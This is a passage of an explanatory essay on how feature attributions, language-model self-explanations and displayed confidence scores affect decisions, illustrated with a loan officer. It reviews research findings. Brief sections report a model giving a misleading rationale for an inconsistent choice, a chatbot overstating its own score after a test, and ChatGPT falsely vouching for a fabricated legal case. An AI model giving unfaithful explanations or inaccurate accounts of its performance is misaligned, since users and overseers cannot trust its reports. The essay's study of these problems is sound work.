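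Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that credit is split evenly among the factors whenever the output stays at zero until all of them are present. They also show that a credit can mislead people about which way to change a factor. Suppose an applicant's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 across applicants with a standard deviation of 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so SHAP gives x a credit of +2. The applicant might take this as a reason to raise x further, which would lower the score.

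Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this problem. Their result covers SHAP and any other method whose credits add up to the difference from the baseline and which treats factors separately when the model does. If the model could be any of a broad class such as neural networks, a user who sees only the credits is not guaranteed to do better than random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, which takes one extra run for the bakery's credit history.

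### Attributions that disagree or change between runs

LIME and SHAP define importance differently, so they can rank the same factors differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the factors in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. On images, however, LIME's and SHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

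In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the explanation methods LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten factors. But LIME's top factor, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP. A bank that displays only the top three reasons would show its officers different reasons depending on which method it used.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that many of these comparisons are between methods that compute different quantities, so their results should be expected to differ. A method is unstable only if it gives different results when run again with the same settings. SHAP can fail this test too. Calculating the credits exactly for d factors requires 2^(d−1) comparisons per factor, so the software usually estimates them from samples. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the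 applicant fixed and ran SHAP five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background cases. On a large consumer credit dataset, the top factor differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs on a transformer, a type of neural network. On two smaller datasets, the most common top factor ranked first in 96–97% of runs.

The credits changed little, but several factors were almost tied, so a small sampling error was enough to reorder them. An officer would see the near-tie in a chart with nearly equal bars, but not in a ranked list of three reasons. She also couldn't rely on a high confidence score as a sign that the list was stable. Hwang and colleagues found that the top factors also changed for predictions above 90% confidence, and on the large credit dataset some models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for borderline ones.

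Developers' choices when building a model can also change its explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of sorting a continuous input, such as age, into bands. At most 5.8% of predictions changed, but in some conditions up to 94% of cases had a large change in SHAP credit though the prediction stayed the same. The ranking of factors barely changed, the reverse of the pattern in Hwang and colleagues' study. Switching to another type of model can also change the attributions for identical predictions, according to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026).

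### Why a language model's reasons may not be its reasons

LIME and SHAP at least calculate their weights from the model's behaviour. If the officer asks a language model why it recommended refusal, the reply is only more generated text, as is any confidence percentage the model states. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the model doesn't consult a record of the computation behind its earlier answer when it produces this text. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't solve this. The lawyers who filed a brief with invented citations had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT replied that the case was real and that they could find it in legal databases.

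Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it sounds reasonable. Sarkar shows that nothing guarantees that a language model's explanations of its own answers are faithful. He concludes that language models cannot explain themselves at all, but their explanations could still be faithful often enough to be useful.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a direct test of faithfulness. A researcher asks a model to judge a story in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, then inserts the word "secretly" and asks again. If the model's judgement changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

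Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how well explanations help an observer predict a model's behaviour. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for binary judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and for an explanation of each. Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a similar case, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

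gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30%, because accuracy rose by 9 of the 30 percentage points available. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations were informative. They were also more useful than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own behaviour that an outsider lacks, which counts against the strongest form of Sarkar's claim.

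Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving it into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

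Unlike that case, most of the misleading explanations did not look like hidden bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if education or occupation changed between the two cases, but no more common if sex or race did. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting complicated judgements into words. Some of the inconsistencies may also be random, because the researchers collected one answer per case and a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026).

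Larger models may explain themselves better, but the evidence is mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues also found that larger Qwen 3 models did better, but they found no clear trend among commercial models. All such tests are indirect because nobody can directly observe a model's reasons. Their conclusions also vary by task and model, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

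The officer can check some stated reasons herself. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between candidates and name what was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about 32% of their specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact really was missing, Rastogi then added a sentence supplying it and, in a separate run, an irrelevant sentence of similar length. In one experiment, among questions where only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the rejected candidate, it was the relevant sentence 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. Two other experiments found no reliable effect. If the software objects that the bakery hasn't supplied a tax return, the officer should first look for the return in the file. If it is missing, supplying it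 may still not change the recommendation.

A model's statements about its own uncertainty have a similar weakness. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that statements such as "I'm uncertain" can change when the context is reworded, even if the underlying situation stays the same.

Some developers try to guarantee faithfulness by building the explanation into the computation. One component selects a few words from a text, and a second makes the prediction from those words alone. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, show how this can still mislead. Given a film review that mentions Iran and says the writer was "disappointed" by the film's length, the first component could classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran" and then pass on only "disappointed". "Disappointed" was the second component's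 only input, but it wasn't the reason for the classification.

### When a short explanation is good enough

A complete explanation would be useless to the officer because, as Ribeiro and colleagues observe, nobody could understand a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of weighted factors. People also leave out most of the causes when they explain their own decisions, and Sarkar notes that these explanations work well enough without mentioning neurons. Kumar and colleagues cite research by Tim Miller showing that people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another by selecting the causes that made the difference. If a colleague asks why the officer refused the bakery, he may want to know how it differed from the café she approved yesterday.

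More detail can make an explanation less useful. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) compare a list of 100 factors with the single fact that another $200 of income would have secured the loan. The single fact is far more useful to the applicant. But they also describe a bank that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, more time in her job and a smaller loan, while concealing that she would have been approved if she were a man. The bank's explanation is true, but the omission could stop her from challenging the decision.

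An omission matters if the missing information would change what the reader should do. For a linear model with independent factors, SHAP's credits omit nothing of this kind, because returning a factor to its average removes exactly that factor's credit from the output. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) rebuilt predictors from explanations and found that they could come close to the original model. In one comparison, a predictor built from SHAP scored 0.895, where 1 is perfect. A plain linear model scored 0.883 on the same task, so there was little complexity for the explanation to leave out.

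The reader's purpose matters as much as the model. If two factors are almost tied, their order is unimportant to an officer who is only checking the list for absurd factors, such as a file number, but it matters a great deal to an applicant who spends a year improving whichever factor comes first.

American lenders must tell applicants they refuse the "principal reasons" for the decision, and many choose these reasons with the explanation methods SHAP or LIME. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) tested whether such reasons would help applicants get approved. With a simple model trained on home-equity loan data, 77.3% of SHAP's four-factor lists and 92.7% of LIME's contained no single factor that the applicant could change to reverse the refusal.

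Part of the failure was unavoidable, because 22.2% of the refused applicants had no route to approval and 36.8% would have had to change several factors together. The remaining 41.0% could have been approved by changing a single factor. SHAP listed such a factor for about 55% of them, and LIME for about 18%.

Even a useful factor could be misleading if the explanation didn't say which way it had to change or by how much. In another loan dataset, one applicant with a monthly income of $4,100 would have been approved only if that income fell by at least $581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of her available credit, would have been approved if she had been using 66%, but not 55%.

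Cheon and colleagues propose a different short list. For each factor, they calculate the share of feasible changes that would lead to approval. In their example, an applicant with three loans and no guarantor would be approved with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works, so that factor scores 1, while age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. On the home-equity data, this method gave an average of 2.3 reasons instead of four, and each could reverse the refusal on its own. It gave no list to applicants for whom no single change would work.

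This list answers the applicant's question, but the loan officer needs to know whether the bakery would repay. A factor that would make the software approve the loan wouldn't necessarily make the bakery a better risk.

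## How people read a displayed confidence and whether experience corrects them

The loan officer can't see how her software arrived at "92% confident", but she has long experience of judging people by how sure they sound. Psychologists have studied this habit closely, and their findings suggest how she might use the number.

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they also tended to overrate how many of the adviser's predictions were right. Price and Stone attributed the preference to a mental shortcut they called the confidence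 heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and more often right.

### Why people believe confident speakers

The shortcut is often sensible. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai and an Italian restaurant. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred the Thai one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Even if Ava never mentions her sister, she will probably sound surer than Ben, and he would do well to give way. Thomas and McFadyen, who first formulated the heuristic in terms of game theory, showed mathematically that it leads such pairs to the best choice. It works only if people express confidence in proportion to what they know, and if speaker and listener want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may know a great deal about a car,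 but the customer has little reason to rely on his confidence because he wants to make a sale.

Pulford and colleagues tested the heuristic on pairs of students who had to pick a suspect from nine photographs. One student had a composite picture that closely matched the suspect, the other had a poor likeness, and neither could see the other's picture. Each earned 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed. The student with the good likeness prevailed in 61% of trials, and the one with the poor likeness in 32%. In a simpler task, comparing the sizes of shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%.

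The effect was about as strong when pairs used instant messaging as when they talked face to face, so plain text can convey confidence well enough. Students with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, and Pulford and colleagues think this may be part of why they were persuasive. The bank's software displays its recommendation before the officer has formed a view, however weak the evidence behind it. If going first does persuade, she may be taking the timing, which is a design decision, as a sign that the recommendation is well founded.

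Even when a speaker's interests differ from the listener's, the listener can have reason to believe a confident speaker who has something to lose by being wrong. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that someone who says "I'm certain" risks more of their reputation than someone who says "I think so". Participants in their experiments were more likely to follow a confident adviser than an unconfident one who gave the same advice. When the advice turned out to be wrong, they trusted the unconfident adviser more. Confident advisers also lost more trust than advisers whom participants had followed for their competence.

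Listeners can impose this penalty only if they find out about the mistake. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 184 people, mostly students, guess strangers' weights from photographs, see an adviser's estimate and revise their guesses. The fictional advisers stated either about 95% or about 30% confidence, and each was either always right or always wrong on the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these five. They gave confident advisers who had been wrong an average credibility rating of 2.23, compared with 2.84 for unconfident advisers who had been wrong. Among advisers who had been right, confidence raised the rating slightly, from 3.67 to 4.00.

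Even after feedback showed that an adviser had been wrong, participants moved an average of 54% of the way towards that adviser's estimates, compared with 84% for advisers who had been right. They had some reason to keep listening, because Sah and colleagues had told them that the advisers saw full-body pictures, whereas participants saw only head and shoulders.

In a second study, participants who received no feedback moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's, and it made no difference whether the adviser was right.

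People vary in how much confidence impresses them, and a taste for thinking evidently does not reliably protect them from overconfident advice. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation itself was highly certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, however, students who enjoyed effortful thinking seemed more drawn to the overconfident adviser.

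### Whether software pays for its mistakes

A program has no reputation to protect and loses nothing when a borrower defaults. Its vendor might lose the bank's business, but only if the bank tracks the program's errors. The vendor may also earn more when officers use the program heavily, which would make its incentives more like the car dealer's than Ava's.

A person who makes a confident mistake in front of colleagues may well sound less sure next time, but a deployed classifier keeps calculating scores the same way until someone retrains or recalibrates it. Chatbots don't reliably adjust either. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which an old Gemini model predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches correctly. It got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14 right.

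Training methods such as fitting a classifier to past loans and RLCR can impose something like a penalty for confident mistakes. If developers trained the software this way and then checked its scores on similar loan files, the officer has good reason to take a high score as a sign of reliability. Many chatbots' stated percentages lack this backing, and the officer can't tell from the display which kind of score she has.

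People also infer confidence that an AI hasn't displayed. *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*, by Colombatto and Fleming, reports seven preregistered experiments in which participants judged an AI to be more confident in its decisions than a human who behaved identically. The gap was smaller for subjective decisions, such as naming an emotion, and it stemmed from participants' existing beliefs about the abilities of AI and humans.

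Participants also took quick answers as a sign of confidence, according to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*. A person's hesitation often reveals doubt, but a delay in software may only mean that the answer is long or the servers are busy.

### Faith in numbers

A confidence score may also gain authority just because it is a number. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing dangerous terrain to fetch food for trapped space explorers. The robots behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One gave reasons in ordinary language, another used ordinary language without giving reasons, and the third displayed only numbers. The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each available action was, but participants didn't know this or which action each number belonged to.

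Participants with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in the numbers. Those with AI training associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking. They found this robot the hardest to understand but still rated it more intelligent. Many also expected the numbers to be useful later for diagnosing faults or predicting what the robot would do. Q-values show which action a robot rates highest but not why, so even properly labelled ones would not have revealed the cause of a failure. Participants without AI training saw the robot as intelligent because they couldn't understand the numbers.

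Participants formed these impressions from videos and didn't have to accept or reject a recommendation. The numbers also weren't confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show that a percentage causes overreliance. It suggests that teaching the bank's staff how AI works might change their reasons for trusting a number without making them trust it less. Ehsan and Riedl distinguish such pitfalls from "dark patterns", which designers create to trick users. The experimenters displayed the Q-values in good faith and didn't expect them to increase trust.

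### What people take a percentage to mean

People can interpret "85% confident" in different ways, even though it looks self-explanatory, unlike an unlabelled Q-value. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medication's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage would tell them.

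Some participants took the displayed confidence as the probability that the answer was correct. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked its answer, and concluded, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during a single interview.

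Each meaning calls for different behaviour. If 85% is the share of the answer that is accurate, a long answer almost certainly contains a mistake, and the reader should look for it. If it is the share taken from a source, the reader still has to check whether the source is right. A reader who believes that the system has already checked the answer has no reason to look for mistakes. Correcting the score's calibration wouldn't help this reader, who would still take 85% to mean that the checking had been done.

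Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. Others found percentages vague without an explanation of how the system had calculated them. The interviewees would forgive a correct answer marked as low confidence, but they regarded a wrong answer marked as high confidence as a serious failure. One said he would probably stop using AI if that happened.

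Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, 77% about legal matters and 59% about everyday questions. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot had provided. Only 14 respondents said that they always verified answers, and 39 said that they never did. These self-reports may be inaccurate, as were the predictions of the pilots who misjudged how they would respond to a false engine alert.

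For the experiment, Warren and colleagues recruited 5,151 American adults who also used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of a single chatbot conversation about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either correct or clearly wrong. The wrong plant advice was to water it every day, and the wrong starting dose was five times the correct one. The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of six displays:

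| Display | High-confidence version | Low-confidence version |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | None | None |
| Text label | "High" | "Low" |
| Prominent chat bubble | "High" | "Low" |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons | None | None |
| Source icons with a sentence | For example, that plant experts agree | For example, that few sources list these instructions |

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales. They then learned whether the answer was correct and rated their trust again.

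Before participants knew which answers were correct, they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a confidence level rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.77 on average and wrong answers at 3.62. Their average ratings for answers marked as high and low confidence were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the indicator influenced them about as much as whether the answer was correct. Both effects were small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The researchers had assigned confidence levels at random, so the indicator could not have helped anyone spot a mistake.

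The choice of display mattered even less, accounting for between 0.2% and 0.4% of the variation in each rating. Text labels produced the most initial trust and percentages the least, a difference of only 0.13 standard deviations, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. Because these comparisons combine the high- and low-confidence versions of each display, they show whether a format increased trust overall, which isn't necessarily desirable, but not whether it helped people respond to the confidence level.

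Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the differences in trust between displays were no longer statistically significant, and correctness accounted for about 49% of the variation in trust. The indicators may still have been useful. A score is a forecast of whether an answer is right, so a sensible reader discards it once the result is known, but the loan officer has to decide before then.

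Trust did fall slightly more after a high-confidence display than after a low-confidence one, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. Warren and colleagues report that confident errors caused the sharpest falls, consistent with Vullioud and colleagues' findings about human advisers, and suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable. But high-confidence displays had tended to produce more favourable ratings at first, so part of the larger fall may reflect a higher starting point. Deliberately lowering the scores would also make them less accurate and could lead people to reject good advice.

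The researchers expected indicators to matter most for medical questions, where people say they want them, but describe the effects there as weaker. The evidence for a weaker effect is thin, because their analysis of the accuracy ratings found no significant difference between topics in the effect of high and low confidence. The experiment may also have understated the effects of all the displays, because participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose.

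### Learning to correct a score

Each participant saw only one conversation, so nobody in that experiment could learn how reliable the scores were. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials each. In every trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence score, rounded to the nearest 10%. They said whether they thought the AI was correct and immediately found out if it was. Each right answer earned them one cent.

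The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so the animation gave no useful information. Because the AI was right half the time, always trusting it would earn no more than guessing. Participants could do better than chance only by learning how the scores related to the AI's accuracy.

Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of score. The middle columns of the table show the median scores before rounding, and the last two show how often participants judged the AI correctly.

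| Kind of score | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved in all four groups. Those shown overconfident scores became better at telling the AI's wrong answers from its correct ones, rather than just more suspicious of it. They accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but by the last ten trials they accepted only 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the correct ones.

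To describe what participants learned, Li and Steyvers used a formula that converts the confidence a system states, c, into the accuracy a person perceives, v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

The expression log(c / (1 − c)) is the log-odds of c. It is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The intercept b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers how a person reads every score. The slope w is sensitivity, or how much that reading changes when the score does. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 reads every score exactly as stated. Someone with w = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative w reads higher confidence as a sign of lower accuracy.

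The formula resembles the corrections developers make, so participants were, in effect, recalibrating the scores in their heads. For a choice between two options, temperature scaling, one such correction, is the same formula with b = 0 and w = 1/T.

Li and Steyvers estimated average starting values of b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. At a stated confidence of 50%, the log-odds are 0, so the perceived log-odds are 0.60, which corresponds to about 65%. At 10%, the calculation is

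0.60 + 0.69 × (−2.20) ≈ −0.92

which corresponds to about 29%. A stated 90% becomes 89%. With these values, the loan officer would take her "92% confident" almost at face value, as 91%, but would read 60% as 71%. She would be too generous with exactly the scores that should make her check the file. Individuals differed widely, however. The standard deviation of w was 1.8, so the average curve may describe few actual people.

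After each trial, the model updates b and w using the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning. Let g be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is g − v, and the updates are

new b = b + α_b × (g − v)

new w = w + α_w × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α_b and α_w determine how far each error moves the person's beliefs. A surprising result changes these beliefs more than an expected one. Because of the last term in the second line, a score of 50% can't change sensitivity, since it favours neither outcome, while an extreme score can change it a lot.

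Suppose someone with the average starting values sees a score of 90% on an AI answer that turns out to be wrong. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. With the average learning rates that Li and Steyvers estimated for wrong answers in the overconfident group, 0.46 for b and 0.05 for w, b falls from 0.60 to 0.19 and w from 0.69 to 0.59. The person would now read 90% as 82% and 50% as 55%. After one confident error, the person trusts every score less but distinguishes between high and low scores almost as much as before.

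In this group, the learning rate for sensitivity to the scores was 0.55 when the AI was right, eleven times the rate when it was wrong. By the end, average baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident group. Sensitivity had risen to between 2.7 and 2.9 in every group except the reversed one, so participants had learned to adjust for the scores' bias and to pay much more attention to the scores.

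Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers classified people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 trials was 60% or lower. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The non-learners in the reversed group ended with an average sensitivity of 0.01, so most had stopped using the scores but had not discovered that they could read them backwards. The learners' sensitivity averaged −2.15. Both learners and non-learners had started out expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy.

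According to the model, learners updated their sensitivity about three times as fast as non-learners when the AI was right and about thirty times as fast when it was wrong. These rates come from the same choices that separated learners from non-learners, so they describe the difference but don't explain it. Fully reversed scores are presumably rare in practice, although the study of reasoning traces found that language models' expressions of doubt can point the wrong way.

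The model predicted 75% of participants' individual choices and reproduced the average learning curves. Li and Steyvers did not compare it with a simpler account in which people trust every score above a cut-off and move the cut-off after a mistake. With only "correct" or "wrong" as possible responses, the two accounts would often predict the same choices. The improvement in performance is therefore better established than the mental process behind it.

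### When feedback is late, rare or missing

The dot task offered very favourable conditions for learning. A person who used the ideal cut-off would have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time, because its scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (the design implies an AUROC above 0.99). The scores for the unsolved mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.71. An officer given scores like these would regularly see low scores on good recommendations and high scores on bad ones, and each such case would push her beliefs in the wrong direction.

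Mistakes were also common, at about 25 in 50 trials. Suppose the officer handles 50 files marked 92%. She should expect four wrong recommendations if the score is well calibrated, and nine if only 82% of the recommendations are right. She could easily attribute the difference to luck, and a loan can take years to default.

The bank doesn't learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the officer can discover that a recommended refusal was wrong only by overruling the software and lending the money. If she trusts high confidence scores enough to follow every refusal that carries one, she will never see evidence that the scores are too high.

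Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, directly tested what happens without feedback. Participants answered two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much influence it had gained or lost.

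When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the reliably correct chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the reliably wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's record made no difference. Trust tended to be high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes, rather than building gradually as a chatbot gave correct answers.

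These chatbots argued their case without displaying a score, so the percentages are little evidence of how persuasive "92% confident" would be. The questions were also difficult. Students in a preliminary test answered only 47% correctly, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the chatbot against. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people learned to discount a human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. An officer who knows the bakery trade may similarly notice an absurd recommendation years before any loan defaults, but she is less likely to notice that a plausible one marked 92% deserved only 80%.

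People are less likely to buy feedback about an adviser who is confident. In another part of their second study, Sah and colleagues let participants give up one lottery ticket to learn how accurate the adviser's next estimate was. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets. Of those with an unconfident adviser, 53% bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Out of five opportunities, the first group bought feedback 1.58 times on average and the second group 0.63 times. The adviser's actual accuracy had no effect on these purchases.

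Participants who never paid moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers' estimates and 42% of the way towards unconfident ones'. Among those who did pay, the adviser's confidence made no difference to how far they moved. People chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The effect of confidence on whether they paid is clearer, because Sah and colleagues assigned the advisers' confidence at random. An inflated score can therefore discourage the checking that would expose it. One reason may be that people take high confidence to mean that the system has double-checked its answer, as the interviewee did.

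Long experience does little to make up for a lack of good feedback. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that extensive practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback reduces people's overconfidence in their own judgements, but that everyday feedback is usually patchy, delayed and biased. Police officers, for example, become more confident with experience that they can detect lies. A loan officer who has used the software for ten years may likewise feel that she knows how reliable a 92% confidence score is, even if she has never had the evidence to check.

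The bank could try to provide that evidence by having officers practise on old files with known outcomes. This might not take long, since Li and Steyvers's participants typically finished the experiment in about nine minutes. However, the experiment does not show whether the lesson would last beyond a single session or carry over to real decisions, and the bank's files would include only applicants who had received loans. Officers would also have to relearn the scores whenever the vendor changed the model. If the bank has enough reliable outcomes for such training, its developers could use the same records to recalibrate the scores once for everybody.

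## What showing confidence does to people's decisions

A confidence score can change people's decisions without improving them. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found this in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, which reports an experiment that much later work builds on. They recruited 72 people online to guess whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each, such as age, occupation and marital status. Participants practised on 20 cases, then did 40 for small bonuses. In each case they gave their own answer, saw information about a model's prediction, and chose whether to keep their answer or use the model's.

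Half of the participants saw a confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the scores were well calibrated. When the score was above 80%, participants who saw it switched to the model's answer more often than those who didn't. At lower scores, seeing the score made little difference. Participants who saw no scores switched at about the same rate whether the model was confident or not. The pattern was the same when the researchers hid the model's prediction and participants had to decide whether to hand the case over to the model.

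The scores therefore did what designers hoped they would do to reliance. Yet final answers were no more accurate with scores than without them.

### Why better-directed reliance didn't help

Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. For any group of cases, the effect of always switching is therefore

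gain in accuracy = model's accuracy − person's accuracy

Suppose that on 100 cases marked 95% confident, the model gets 95 right and a person gets 85 right. The person would gain ten correct answers by always switching to the model's answer. If the model gets 55 right on 100 cases marked 55%, and the person gets 50, always switching still gains five. The low score is a good reason to doubt the model, but the person's own answer is even less likely to be right.

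On average, Zhang and colleagues' participants were less accurate than the model at every confidence level, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them. They could have reached 75% accuracy by accepting every prediction. To do better, they would have needed to know which of their own answers were correct. High confidence scores also made little difference, because participants had usually agreed with the model on those cases from the start, so the extra switching affected few answers.

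A low score is more useful to someone who knows things the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to create this situation by training a second model without marital status, the most informative of the eight facts, and telling participants it was missing. Having the extra fact made no clear difference to how often participants switched. But the second model was right 83% of the time on ordinary test data, compared with 84% for the full model, so the fact gave participants very little advantage. A loan officer who knows that the bakery's owner has just changed banks may have a much larger one.

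In a follow-up, nine more people saw a bar chart of SHAP credits instead of a score. They switched about equally often at all confidence levels, although the researchers had thought that a prediction without any strong factors might look doubtful and make people cautious. The participants' final answers were no more accurate than those of people who saw neither chart nor score. Nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect on accuracy, but they were enough to show that the chart prompted less switching than the scores did.

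### Advisers better and worse than the user

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers varied the accuracy of the AI adviser. They asked 135 people to name the objects in distorted photographs, choosing from 16 categories. Each participant answered alone, then saw advice from one of three image classifiers and could change their answer. One classifier was less accurate than the average person, one was about equal and one was better. Some participants saw only the classifier's top choice, while others saw its confidence in all 16 categories, with darker green for higher confidence. Everyone learned the right answer after each of the 192 photographs.

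| Classifier's accuracy | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below the average person's | +56% | −23% |
| About equal | +41% | No clear effect |
| Above the average person's | −30% | +14% |

Changes in odds look larger than the changes in accuracy they represent. If participants would otherwise have been right 70% of the time, a 23% fall in the odds lowers their accuracy to about 64%, and a 14% rise increases it to about 73%.

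People who saw the best classifier's confidence switched less and did better. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that the scores let participants who were sure of their own answer keep it when the classifier was unsure. People who saw the worst classifier's confidence switched more and did worse. This could be because the classifier was inaccurate or because its scores were the most poorly calibrated, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The display also suggested alternatives to the top choice, so confidence scores alone may not explain the results. Whatever the cause, a bank shouldn't assume that showing a score is harmless when the software is weak.

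### Scores that are ten points out

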